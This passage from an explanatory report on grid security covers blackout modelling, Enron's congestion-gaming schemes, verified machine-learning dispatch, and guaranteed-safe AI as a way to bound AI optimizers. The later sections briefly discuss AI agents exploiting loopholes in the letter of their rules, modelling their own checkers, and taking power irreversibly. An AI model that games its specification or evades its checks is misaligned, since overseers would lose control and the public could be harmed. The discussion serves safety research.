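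On two test grids, the sizes of blackouts simulated with OPA followed a power law similar to that in NERC's records for 1984 to 1998, but only when the researchers suitably coordinated new generation with line upgrades and demand growth. Other comparisons are looser. Records from five countries and regions give exponents between 1.3 and 2.0 for the probability density of blackout sizes, while several cascade models give 1.4 to 1.6. These differences would mean very different risks of large blackouts. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance of exceeding a given size falls to about a third for a size ten times as large, compared with a tenth if the exponent is 2.0.

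### Can preventing small blackouts cause large ones?

Dobson and colleagues also used OPA to test what happens when overloaded lines are kept from failing whenever fewer than ten are overloaded, as if operators had become better at handling minor trouble. Small cascades became less common, but after the simulated grid had adjusted over the long term, large ones became more common. Fewer small blackouts led to fewer upgrades, so the lines ran closer to their limits. The researchers compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a very large fire is possible.

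The N-1 rule also prevents small blackouts, but it does not necessarily have this side effect. In the experiment, only a blackout led to an upgrade, whereas planners who follow the N-1 rule upgrade a line when a *simulated* failure would overload it, even if no customer has lost power. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, changed OPA to work this way. Before each cascade, they tested a list of single outages and raised the limit of any line that one of them would overload. The simulated grid still settled into a long-term balance.

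Ren and colleagues point out that market participants may soon use the capacity that an upgrade adds, and compare this to widening a road, which relieves congestion only until more drivers use it. Suppose a new line raises the secure transfer between two regions from 400 to 600 MW, and 400 MW is flowing. The grid then has 200 MW more margin than the N-1 rule requires, but if power is cheaper at the sending end, the next dispatch may use all of it. Cost minimization thus uses up the margin beyond the rule but preserves the margin the rule requires, so the grid has no more protection against a second failure than the rule provides.

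Safety work that is not a constraint in the calculation has no such protection. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, studied 11 North American disturbances for the US Department of Energy. They found that the prospect of deregulation had discouraged investment in capacity for more than a decade and reduced maintenance, and that utilities had also cut planning staff. After the western blackout of August 1996, the regional council identified technical problems that had all been reported to it in earlier years. The council had since lost much of the expertise needed to fix them. Hauer had worked on those earlier planning efforts, so he was not a detached observer, but the finding fits the blackout, which began when the grid was in a condition that nobody had adequately studied.

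### Objections to the drift theory

A power law is weak evidence for the theory because other processes can produce one. Dobson and colleagues discuss an alternative model by Stubna and Fowler, in which engineers spend a limited budget on barriers that stop blackouts from spreading. Even if they spend it optimally, blackout sizes have a heavy tail, without any slow drift toward a critical point. The model fits NERC's data better if the engineers misallocate some of the money.

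Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, challenged the theory using North American records for 1984 to 2002. They agreed that blackout sizes follow a power law. However, the simple models that inspired the theory predict that the times between blackouts follow an exponential distribution, and the records contained more very long gaps than that distribution predicts. About 30 percent of blackouts also happened in July and August, while earlier work had found no seasonal cycle.

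These findings count against the simplest version of the theory, but they do not rule out drift. If blackouts happen at random but more often in summer, the times between them will not follow a single exponential distribution. A grid could drift toward its limits over decades and still fail more often in hot weather.

In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues later applied the model to a detailed network of the western grid. This network is more realistic than a 118-bus test case, but three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2007 paper, so the validation was not independent.

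The theory also relies on growing demand. In 2007 the researchers considered it conservative to assume that North American growth would continue, but US electricity use stayed nearly flat until about 2020. If the theory is right, grids should have drifted toward their limits more slowly in those years, unless their owners also put off upgrades. Data centers have since made demand grow again. Dobson and colleagues left open how close real grids are to the long-term balance in their model. They also warned against assuming that running near the critical point is a mistake, because using the lines more heavily has economic benefits.

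### How traders made money from congestion in California

The clearest cases of people searching for flaws in grid rules come from California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. The state's system operator divided most of California into a few large zones, and companies told it a day ahead how much power they planned to move between them. If the plans exceeded a line's limit, the operator charged companies for each megawatt scheduled in the congested direction and paid companies to schedule power the opposite way, since opposite flows cancel out.

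Lawyers for the energy company Enron described its traders' methods in December 2000 memos, which FERC published in May 2002. In a method called Death Star, traders scheduled power through California against the congested direction and collected the payment for relieving congestion. They also scheduled the same amount back to its starting point over lines outside the California operator's control. The two schedules canceled out, so no generator changed its output and the congestion remained.

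Another method exploited a gap between the market's rules and the physical grid. When a line was out of service, the operator set its capacity to zero but still accepted schedules on it. Traders could schedule a flow they knew the operator would cancel and collect the congestion payment anyway. In a method called Load Shift, they overstated demand in one zone and understated it in another, which made the line between the zones look congested. They could then correct the false figures and get paid for relieving the congestion. Enron also owned rights to congestion revenue on that line. According to the memo, Load Shift made a profit of about $30 million in 2000.

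Generators could do something similar with real power stations. The day-ahead market enforced limits between zones but ignored most limits within them. Suppose several plants with a total capacity of 1,000 MW share a line that can carry 700 MW. Their fuel costs $30 per megawatt-hour, and the zone's price is $50. If they sell 700 MW, they earn $14,000 an hour after fuel costs. If they sell 1,000 MW, the operator has to cut 300 MW before delivery. With strong competition, the plants would return most of the $30 they saved on fuel for each megawatt-hour cut. If no other plants can relieve the line, they may return nothing and keep the full $50, which would raise their earnings to $29,000 an hour.

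FERC's staff concluded in March 2003 that many of the trading methods had broken the California operator's rules. They also found that a supply shortage and a badly designed market were the root causes of the crisis. FERC revoked Enron's right to sell power at market prices that June. Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's western trading, had already pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

In 2009 California replaced its zonal market with one that set a price at each bus and included limits inside the old zones. In the example, the price at the plants would fall to about $30 once the line was full, so selling an extra 300 MW would earn them nothing.

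### Higher prices or a less secure grid?

A false schedule can have the same effect as a limit that is too high. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW, and companies have scheduled 1,100 MW. A trader then schedules 100 MW in the opposite direction that will never flow. The net schedule is now 1,000 MW, but the expected flow is still 1,100 MW. Operators have to cut the flow by 100 MW just before or during the delivery hour. They monitor actual flows, so they can usually keep the line within its limit, but this takes attention and generating capacity that they may need elsewhere.

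California had rolling blackouts on six days between January and May 2001, but it had no cascading blackout during the crisis. Supply was too short to meet demand and keep enough reserve, so operators protected the grid by cutting off groups of customers in turn. Dry weather had reduced hydroelectric output, many plants were out of service, and the largest utilities could no longer reliably pay for power.

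The congestion schemes therefore mainly raised costs, although they also made operators' work harder. Withholding real generation threatened supply more directly. In recordings that a Washington State utility released in 2005, an Enron trader asks staff at a small Las Vegas plant to invent a reason to shut down. The plant went offline on January 17, 2001, which reduced supply on a day when operators were already imposing rolling blackouts, though one small plant did not cause the shortage.

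### Blind solvers and people who search

People, not dispatch software, devised Death Star, by studying how the operator measured congestion and how much of the grid it could see. A solver receives a list of limits and costs and returns the cheapest dispatch that stays within the limits. If a limit is missing, the solution may exceed it, but only if that makes the dispatch cheaper. The solver does not look for missing limits, submit false data or carry an exploit from one run to the next. Once an operator corrects a wrong rating, that error no longer affects the dispatch.

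Traders responded differently to corrections. In July 2000, California's grid operator banned collecting a congestion payment and then canceling the schedule. The ban did not stop the trading strategy known as Death Star, which did not depend on canceling schedules.

In the blackouts that investigators have reconstructed, either the dispatch met the limits it was given or operators had lost track of the grid. None began with a solver searching for a flaw in the security rules. In the documented cases, only people deliberately searched for flaws, and in California they mostly wanted payments. But people can also mislead a solver, because companies supply many of its inputs, including offers, schedules and the availability of their plants. If those inputs are false, the solver finds the cheapest dispatch for a grid that differs from the real one.

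Correcting inputs one at a time is not enough to stop people who keep looking for new ones to falsify. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards enforceable, also banned manipulation of electricity markets. FERC's 2006 rule under the act prohibits any scheme to defraud, rather than listing forbidden schedules, so it also covers methods that traders have not yet invented.

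## Can dispatch by machine learning be held to the same rule?

A conventional solver returns a dispatch that satisfies the limits in its model, though a limit may itself be wrong. Researchers can train a neural network to replace the solver by showing it many solved examples until it can predict the cheapest dispatch directly from the demand at each bus. Those examples were solved under the limits, but nothing forces the network's own answers to satisfy them.

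Machine learning is attractive for dispatch because it is fast. An operator has to repeat the dispatch calculation every few minutes, accounting for thousands of possible outages, while wind and solar output keep changing. Ideally, the operator would solve the problem for many possible levels of wind and sun. On one machine, 1,000 scenarios take about 17 minutes if each solution takes a second, but only 10 seconds if each takes 10 milliseconds. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier neural network that solved the DC version of the problem 100 times as fast as a conventional solver.

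### Why a small average error is not enough

Training usually minimizes the average squared difference between the neural network's output and the solver's. In the three-bus case with 300 MW of load, the cheap generator should produce 240 MW. Predictions of 239 and 241 MW have the same squared error, but the first is secure and the second breaks the outage limit on line 1-2. If errors are equally likely above and below the correct value, about half the predictions will break a binding limit like this one, however small the average error is.

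Errors can also be far larger in situations missing from the training data. In *AT-SKM-Net*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a plain neural network on a 118-bus test grid with various lines out of service. For outages in the training data, its dispatches were on average within 0.14 percent of the optimal cost and barely exceeded any line or generator limit. For outages outside the training data, they were still within 1.5 percent on average, but the largest limit violation was about 21,000 times as large.

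Developers can train a model with a penalty for violations, which tends to make them smaller and rarer but doesn't rule them out in a new case.

### Correcting the output or restricting it

One remedy is projection, which moves an unacceptable prediction to a nearby dispatch that satisfies the limits. Suppose the network predicts 246 MW at bus 1 and 52 MW at bus 3, a total of 298 MW for a 300 MW load. Adding 1 MW to each restores the balance. Shifting 7 MW from bus 1 to bus 3 then gives 240 and 60 MW, which is secure. But projection does not minimize cost. A prediction of 230 and 70 MW is already secure, so projection would not change it, even though it costs $400 an hour more than necessary.

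Developers can also restrict which dispatches the network can produce. With a completion layer, the network predicts the output of every generator but one, and the last generator covers the difference between supply and demand. This design, which Venzke and colleagues used, guarantees balance, but the last generator may exceed its own limits. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, describes networks that use completion or repair layers to produce dispatches that satisfy all the constraints.

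A gauge map goes further by using a fixed formula to turn any network output into an acceptable dispatch. In the three-bus case, the network could produce a number u between −1 and 1, and the formula would set the cheap generator to 120 + 120u megawatts, which is always between 0 and 240 MW. With many generators and lines, such formulas often need a starting dispatch known to be well inside the limits. Zhang and colleagues consider these methods poorly suited to limits that change from case to case, as they do whenever a line trips.

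*LOOP-MAC* (2023) applies gauge maps to a virtual power plant, a group of small devices that sells power as if it were one station. The method guarantees that each device stays within its own limits. It reduces the gap between the power the group promised and the power it delivers, but doesn't guarantee to close it, because the gap depends on all the devices together. The flow on a power line also depends on many generators together, so guaranteeing each generator's own limits would not be enough to satisfy the N-1 rule.

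### Checking each answer

An operator can also run ordinary contingency analysis on the neural network's dispatch, without considering how the network produced it. In the linear model, the outage factors make this check fast. If the dispatch fails the check, the operator discards it and uses a conventional solver, so a bad prediction causes a delay but does not reduce security. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that AI with high-consequence tasks on the grid may need a fallback and manual control.

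The conventional solver used as a fallback also has to meet the dispatch deadline. A neural network is most likely to fail in conditions that are rare in its training data, such as extreme demand with several lines out. If the solver needs four minutes of a five-minute cycle, the operator has to reject a bad prediction within the first minute. Running the solver and the neural network together from the start would avoid the delay but save no computing.

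Contingency analysis shows whether a dispatch is secure, but not whether it is close to the cheapest. In a linear problem, prices can supply that second check. In the three-bus case, a price of $60 at bus 3 and a shadow price of $40 on the 240 MW limit prove that no secure dispatch costs less than

$60 × 300 − $40 × 240 = $8,400 an hour

A neural network could predict both the dispatch and these prices. If it predicted prices of $55 and $35, the formula would give a weaker but still valid bound of $8,100. A dispatch costing $8,800 would then be at most $700 an hour too expensive. The bound holds as long as the implied price at each generator's bus is no higher than that generator's cost.

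### Proving a bound for every input

Each answer can be checked only after the neural network has produced it. Venzke and colleagues introduced a way to determine beforehand the most a neural network could violate a limit for any demand within a stated range.

Their method relies on the simple structure of a common type of neural network. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In the three-bus case, the correct output of the cheap generator for a load of d megawatts is

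d − max(0, d − 240)

A network with one neuron could represent this exactly, but training might leave it slightly off, at

d − 0.98 × max(0, d − 240)

At a load of 300 MW, this network would send 241.2 MW, which is 1.2 MW too much. We can find the worst case for loads up to 400 MW by checking the neuron's two states. When the load is below 240 MW, the neuron's output is zero and the dispatch is secure. Above 240 MW, the violation is 0.02 × (d − 240), which rises to 3.2 MW at a load of 400 MW. Test data that stopped at 300 MW would show a violation of at most 1.2 MW.

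An operator who knew this bound could subtract 3.2 MW from every output and stay within the limit at any load in the range. At 300 MW of load, the cheap generator would then produce 238 MW, and the dispatch would cost $80 an hour more than the optimum.

A network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Venzke and colleagues represented each neuron's state with a variable that is either 0 or 1, then used an optimization solver to search for the largest violation. If the solver finishes the search, the result is exact. To speed up the search, they also fixed the state of any neuron that never changed state in the training or test data. That is safe only if no other load in the range would change the state of those neurons, or if the network in use has the same neurons fixed.

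The tests used grids of up to 300 buses. The true worst-case violation was up to ten times as large as the worst in the sampled data, and it occurred at the edges of the range of demand. Training on a wider range of demand than the network would later face reduced the worst case. The proofs used the DC model and a fixed grid with every line in service, so they did not cover outages.

In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) added the physical equations to the training of neural networks and obtained smaller worst-case violations than with conventional networks. Later researchers made a search for the worst violations part of the training, but repeating the search at every step was too slow for large grids.

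In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) replaced that search with a faster approximation called bound propagation. If the inputs to a neuron lie within known ranges, simple arithmetic gives a range that must contain its output. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the network's final answer. Training then reduces the worst violation that range allows.

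Giraud and colleagues' neural network predicts the voltage at every bus, and the AC equations then give the flows. Each line's flow depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so a proof about one line can ignore most of the neural network's outputs. They report the first complete verification of all operating limits for large AC networks of this type, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Verification here means proving an upper bound on each violation, and that bound may be above zero.

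The predicted voltages also do not exactly match the actual demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1 percent across the grid, or 100 MW on a 10,000 MW system. Their limits, like those of Venzke and colleagues, apply to the intact grid.

### Two methods that include outages

In *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025) applied bound propagation directly to the N-1 dispatch problem, without training a network. They wrote the problem as a chain of simple operations, like the layers of a neural network. The inputs are the permitted ranges of generation and flexible demand. The output is the market surplus, which is the value of electricity to customers minus generation costs and penalties for broken limits.

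The tests used 275 cases from the third Grid Optimization Competition, the largest with 8,316 buses and 6,289 outages. On a graphics processor, the largest grid took an average of 23.8 seconds per time period. For grids of up to 617 buses, a conventional solver found the true optimum. The bound differed from it by an average of less than 4 percent at every size, and by 22.6 percent in the worst case. On larger grids the conventional solver ran into memory limits, so nobody knows how close those bounds are.

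The bound can be loose because the arithmetic treats related quantities as if they varied independently. If x lies between 0 and 240, the method places x − x between −240 and 240, although the answer is always zero.

The method certifies that no permitted dispatch can achieve a surplus above the bound. It does not find a dispatch or show that a secure one exists. Its main use is to screen out hopeless cases, because a negative bound means that every possible dispatch has a negative surplus. In 89 of the 275 cases, the bound was negative for at least one time period. On the 617-bus grid, computing the bound took on average about one fifteen-thousandth of the time the conventional solver needed, but the solver also produced a dispatch.

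Zhang and colleagues' network predicts both the dispatch and the limits that are likely to bind. A correction stage then restores the balance at every bus. After that, it repeatedly samples the limits, finds the one in the sample with the largest violation, and moves the dispatch just far enough to satisfy it. In the tests, 80 percent of each sample came from the limits the network had predicted and the rest was random, so the correction could still find limits that the network had missed.

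They trained it on 70 percent of the line outages and tested it on the others as well. The results for outages outside the training data were:

| Test grid | Conventional solver (ms) | AT-SKM-Net (ms) | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 14.8 | 5.0 | 0.008% |
| 118 buses | 31.6 | 8.1 | 0.025% |
| 300 buses | 64.4 | 10.6 | 0.110% |

No corrected dispatch in the tests violated a limit by more than the tolerance of 0.00001. The correction takes up part of the time saved, so the method is only three to six times as fast as the conventional solver. The plain network took less than a tenth of a millisecond but violated limits.

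The tests found zero violations, but this is not proven for every input. Zhang and colleagues prove that the corrections converge toward an acceptable dispatch on average, but not that they reach one within a set number of steps. The tests were also fairly narrow. The researchers scaled all loads by the same percentage, to between 80 and 120 percent of normal, so the pattern of demand across the grid never changed. They also excluded any outage that split the grid or left no acceptable dispatch.

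The tests also appear to cover only part of the N-1 rule. Zhang and colleagues define the problem as finding one dispatch that works for the intact grid and every outage. But their 57-bus problem has 174 inequality limits, which is exactly enough for the upper and lower limits of seven generators and 80 lines in a single state of the grid. Including all 79 outages would require more than 12,000. Each tested dispatch therefore seems to work for the grid with one specific line out. An operator could use it after that line had failed, but preventive security requires a dispatch that is safe whichever line fails next.

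Both studies use the DC model, so they do not cover voltage. They also take their ratings from the dispatch model, so, like any check that does this, they miss errors in those ratings.

### Can a language model write the problem down?

All these methods assume that an engineer has already formulated the problem correctly. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can formulate it from written requests. The benchmark has 121 tasks at four levels. The easiest give explicit numbers, such as a 10 percent increase in load at one bus. Others require the model to work out what a heatwave does to line limits, or to add features such as N-1 constraints, and the hardest require both.

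Gemini 3.0 Pro did best, averaging 37 percent when the researchers included worked examples. It solved 94 percent of the easiest tasks, but none of the six models solved any of the hardest. When the researchers added sample code and guidance on turning descriptions into numbers, GPT-5.2 solved 27 percent of the hardest tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 23 percent. Some failures were ordinary programming errors in otherwise sound formulations. All six models date from 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

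The scoring may also overstate how safe a correct answer is. A solution counts as correct if its optimal cost matches the reference. In the three-bus case, a program that included only the loss of line 1-3 would still pass with the right cost of $8,400, because the other two outages don't affect the optimum. If the rating of line 1-2 later rose to 280 MW, the same program would send 280 MW and break the 260 MW limits it had left out. An operator would need a separate check against the official contingency list instead of the program's own constraints.

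### Volta: AI in the British control room

Grid operators already use AI to monitor lines, isolate faults and forecast supply and demand, according to Stewart and colleagues. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), the successor to National Grid ESO, also wants to use AI for dispatch, through a group of projects called Volta.

In Britain, companies decide which of their plants will run, as *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* (Woodhouse, 2026) explains, and there is no central dispatch calculation like PJM's. NESO then adjusts the companies' decisions close to delivery, often by paying wind farms in the north to produce less and plants farther south to produce more.

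The central Volta project is the Grand Optimiser, a partnership with Tapestry, part of Alphabet's innovation lab X. The registration document, NESO's *Volta* (2025), describes a seven-month, £1.625 million desk-based design study planned to start in May 2025. The eventual solver would have one to five minutes to schedule energy and reserve together within thermal, contingency, voltage and stability limits.

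In this design, machine learning is used mainly to forecast demand, generation and the state of the network. An optimizer with explicit security constraints then uses those forecasts to calculate the dispatch. If the forecasts are wrong, the dispatch may still be secure only for the predicted conditions and not for the actual ones.

Two smaller projects are closer to use. One is a £1.6 million tool for predicting demand in real time. NESO estimates that, at £100 per megawatt-hour, reducing the average error by 50 MW would save about £43 million a year. The other is an AI scheduling adviser. Staff currently use a largely manual 47-step process to decide which plants to schedule between a day and four hours ahead. NESO says the £1 million project would investigate whether AI could "recommend and test scenarios" for that decision.

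Under the published plans, the AI therefore makes proposals and control room staff decide on them. *Volta programme*, a presentation by the program's manager, Ahmadi, includes a roadmap from 2025 in which both tools would run alongside the control room's normal work in 2026 and the complete system would do so in 2027. The presentation also mentions "enhanced or automated operator decision support", so NESO may automate more of the process later.

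NESO also planned to divide the work in its existing balancing system between engineers and software. From April 2026, engineers would set the limit for a constrained part of the grid, and an optimizer would compare prices and plants' technical data within that limit, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*.

### SAGEflex: coordinating millions of small devices

A central calculation may not be practical for some future dispatch problems. Britain expects to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. Small changes in when these devices use power could replace several large power stations, but one control room could not easily communicate with every device and optimize them all.

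SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project, studied how to coordinate them with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error to act together. It ran from February 2025 to May 2026 under Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI. Thomas Morstyn, a power systems researcher, led the project with Jakob Foerster, who specializes in multi-agent learning. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting the technique.

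A guarantee would have to cover the devices' combined behavior. If a million 7-kilowatt car chargers started at the same moment, demand would jump by 7,000 megawatts, even though every charger was within its own limit. As with the data centers in Virginia, the danger comes from many devices reacting in the same way at once.

The project aimed to develop safety specifications, a series of increasingly difficult test problems, and a software platform for training and comparing learned controllers. The platform would later support ARIA's "gatekeeper", a system meant to check an AI's actions against a safety specification. PSAL Oxford's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two main results. One is a learning method that coordinates large groups of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The other is a demonstration that AI data centers could help stabilize grid frequency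 by rapidly limiting the power their processors use. The page describes neither as providing a formal safety guarantee.

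## What does the rule offer as a template for bounding AI optimizers?

An operator who checks every dispatch against explicit limits is already doing, for one kind of problem, what some researchers propose for AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call their approach guaranteed-safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect the world.
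- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable and which must not happen.
- A verifier uses the world model to check the AI against the specification. It produces a proof that the AI complies, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The verifier can examine the AI's output without anyone having to understand how the AI arrived at it. Testing an AI on many examples can also reveal unsafe behavior, but cannot rule it out in cases nobody tried.

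### The three parts on a power grid

Dalrymple and colleagues mention power grids only as infrastructure to protect, and they do not discuss the N-1 rule. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense of the approach, calls the control of electrical grids a good fit but does not match the parts one by one. The comparison in this table is therefore an interpretation of the framework, and its inventors might draw it differently:

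| Part of the framework | Counterpart on the grid | Main weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Network model, starting from the state estimate | Leaves out some relays and controls |
| Safety specification | Contingency list and equipment ratings | Covers only listed failures, and ratings can be wrong |
| Verifier | Contingency analysis | Checks one dispatch at a time |

Some parts of the rule could go on either side of this division. The contingency list describes which failures can happen, so it could also belong to the world model. A line's rating is both a limit and a factual claim about how much power the line can carry.

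Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. On their scales, the contingency list and ratings fit level 3 of 7, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties. Contingency analysis tries every listed outage in the linear model, so a pass proves that none of them would break a limit in that model. Proofs of this kind belong to level 9 of 10. The network model comes closest to level 3 of 5, which covers models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physics, and DC power flow could not qualify because its solutions never satisfy the full AC equations.

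The grid therefore combines a strong verifier with a weaker world model, as the unknown relay settings and outdated estimates in past blackouts showed.

The framework also goes beyond the N-1 rule in that its world model should cover every effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, overestimate the danger. Suppose a line fault might disconnect anything from 0 to 300 MW of data center load. An ordinary N-1 simulation assumes no load is lost, while a conservative model would allow for any loss in that range and require every limit to hold throughout. If generators absorb the surplus in fixed shares, each line's flow in the linear model changes in proportion to the lost load, so checking 0 and 300 MW covers every value in between. Texas planners do something similar when they assume that a data center will disconnect unless its owner shows otherwise.

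A conservative model can be vague and still support a guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction can be reliable without specifying the exact temperature.

If the model is wrong, however, the proof may not apply. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

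(1 − ε)ⁿ

Dispatching every five minutes means 105,120 steps a year. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the formula guarantees only a 35 percent chance of a year without a violation. The real chance could be much higher, because many modeling errors do no harm, but the proof would not show that.

### Why the grid is an encouraging precedent

Operators have run cost-minimizing software inside security limits for decades, and they can see what the limits cost. In the three-bus case, loosening the binding limit by 1 MW would save $40 an hour, which an operator can weigh against the harm from a failure. The cost of restricting an AI agent could be calculated in a comparable way only if the agent's work had a measurable value.

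The check is also separate from the optimizer, so an operator can replace a conventional solver with a neural network and keep the same network model, contingency list and contingency analysis. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly expect that once AI developers have a specification and a way to verify it, each new system will take less work to check, so developers will have less reason to skip the check. Outsiders can also read and challenge an explicit specification, as regulators do with contingency lists.

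Grid operators and regulators have revised their specification after accidents. The 1965 blackout led utilities to agree on common criteria, and repeated disconnections of data centers led to new rules for large loads. But many of these revisions came only after a failure, so the method depends on society being able to survive those failures.

Researchers are now applying the same kind of check to less predictable optimizers. Reinforcement learning normally maximizes average reward, which does not rule out a rare catastrophic action. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a separate layer therefore enforces the safety limits while the learned controller runs. The controller also worked on a large transmission grid it had not been trained on.

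*Grid-Agent* (2025) uses language models to plan how to bring a grid back within its limits. The software tests each plan in an isolated environment before it can affect the grid, and it can automatically reverse changes. When a system uses several agents, the messages between them also need checking. *GridAnchor* (2026) points out that earlier work on multi-agent grid control trained the agents to act well but did not verify these messages during operation.

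### Dalrymple's case for proofs as well as tests

David Dalrymple was directing ARIA's Safeguarded AI program when the Iberian blackout happened. Weeks later, Dalrymple argued in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) that AI could detect trouble on a grid faster than people and reduce the cost of caution. Operators do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil fuel plants ready even when renewable power is plentiful. Dalrymple puts Britain's balancing costs at more than £3 billion a year, though only part of that pays for safety margins.

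Dalrymple gives three reasons why testing alone would not make such an AI safe enough:

- Tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. An AI might handle equipment failures in many kinds of weather but fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds reduce solar output.
- Fixing one failure can create another. If an AI wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high, engineers might forbid shutdowns above a certain level of demand. That rule could then block a necessary emergency shutdown.
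- Good test results do not give a guarantee for situations that the test designers did not anticipate, such as a cyberattack that disables several substations at once.

The nuclear industry's standards show how much evidence a guarantee can take. According to Dalrymple, they often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure per year. To show this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure. Simulation could supply those years quickly, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

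Under Dalrymple's proposal, grid experts would work with AI to turn requirements, such as a minimum voltage, into equations. The AI would then have to prove that its actions would meet those requirements under all the conditions in a model of the grid. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the AI, and operators would keep monitoring whether the real grid still matched the model.

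Contingency analysis already avoids the first problem for a single dispatch, because it tries every listed failure instead of a sample. Dalrymple's proofs would go further by covering how a controller behaves in every state the model allows, but they would still depend on the model. A proof that assumed every Spanish power plant followed the voltage rules could have passed on the morning of the blackout. Monitoring might have revealed that plants were absorbing less reactive power than expected, but the warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it before the final 27 seconds.

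### Can anyone specify what a general agent should do?

A grid may be an unusually easy case. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the work of a highly capable person in almost any field. He is responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt the practices of other engineering professions and write detailed specifications. Byrnes previously worked at an engineering company where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a solar probe.

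As Byrnes describes it, high-reliability engineering starts with knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters. Engineers also need to know the conditions it will face. They build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, then compare those predictions with many measurements from tests. A mismatch can reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, nobody could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AI with the same ability would be valuable because it could work out what to do when no person knew. Byrnes writes that "nobody knows" what such an AI should be doing at any given time.

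Byrnes still sees these engineering practices as the bare minimum for AI developers, because AIs will have to behave acceptably without a rehearsal the first time they have a chance to take power irreversibly. The essay offers no method for applying the practices, but it suggests that a specification would probably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its individual actions.

One reader replied that engineers could aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks. Byrnes compared this to making a car reliable on a warm, dry indoor track when people will eventually drive it fast in cold rain. Neural networks for dispatch have a similar problem with line outages that were missing from their training data, but a grid operator can run the contingency check on those outages too.

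Another reader, drawing on Nancy Leveson's work on preventing industrial accidents, suggested specifying only the outcomes that must not happen and the conditions that make them possible. If lightning must not strike a machine, for example, engineers should design the system so that the machine is never outside in a thunderstorm. A third reader proposed starting with the law, since it already tells people what they may not do.

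Byrnes had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that an AI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. If it obeys their spirit instead, the list adds nothing to "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys even that. What happened in California supports the warning about loopholes, since banning one of the electricity traders' schemes did not stop another.

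The N-1 rule nevertheless shows that engineers can bound a system without specifying what it should do. The operator specifies only the limits, and the solver calculates how much each generator should produce, finding a dispatch that no person could have written down beforehand. This works because the operator can recognize an unacceptable dispatch before using it, for instance by checking whether a predicted flow exceeds 240 MW.

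For a general agent, that recognition is the difficult part. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues describe safety specifications as routine for automated controllers but increasingly difficult as AI systems work in more open-ended settings.

The two sides therefore largely agree on where the approach is suitable. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it for grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, and argues that many narrow applications could together have a wide reach. A commenter on the paper asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. If that fraction is small, companies will have a strong reason to use general agents without a verifier.

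### Six conditions for transferring the rule

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, listed what would make an industry suitable for an early demonstration. The criteria include settled science, behavior that is not too sensitive to starting conditions, and an existing method of control for comparison. The six conditions below draw partly on those criteria and partly on the grid's own record:

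| Condition | Dispatch solver | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Yes for power flows, less so for relays and controls | No, because it also deals with people and institutions |
| A short list of failures | Yes, if most entries are single failures | Only for some specific dangers |
| Independent failures | In part | Doubtful, especially among copies of one model |
| An optimizer that does not model its checker | Yes | No |
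| Recoverable failure | Usually, at a high cost | Not always |
| Authority to stop | Yes | Only while people control the hardware |

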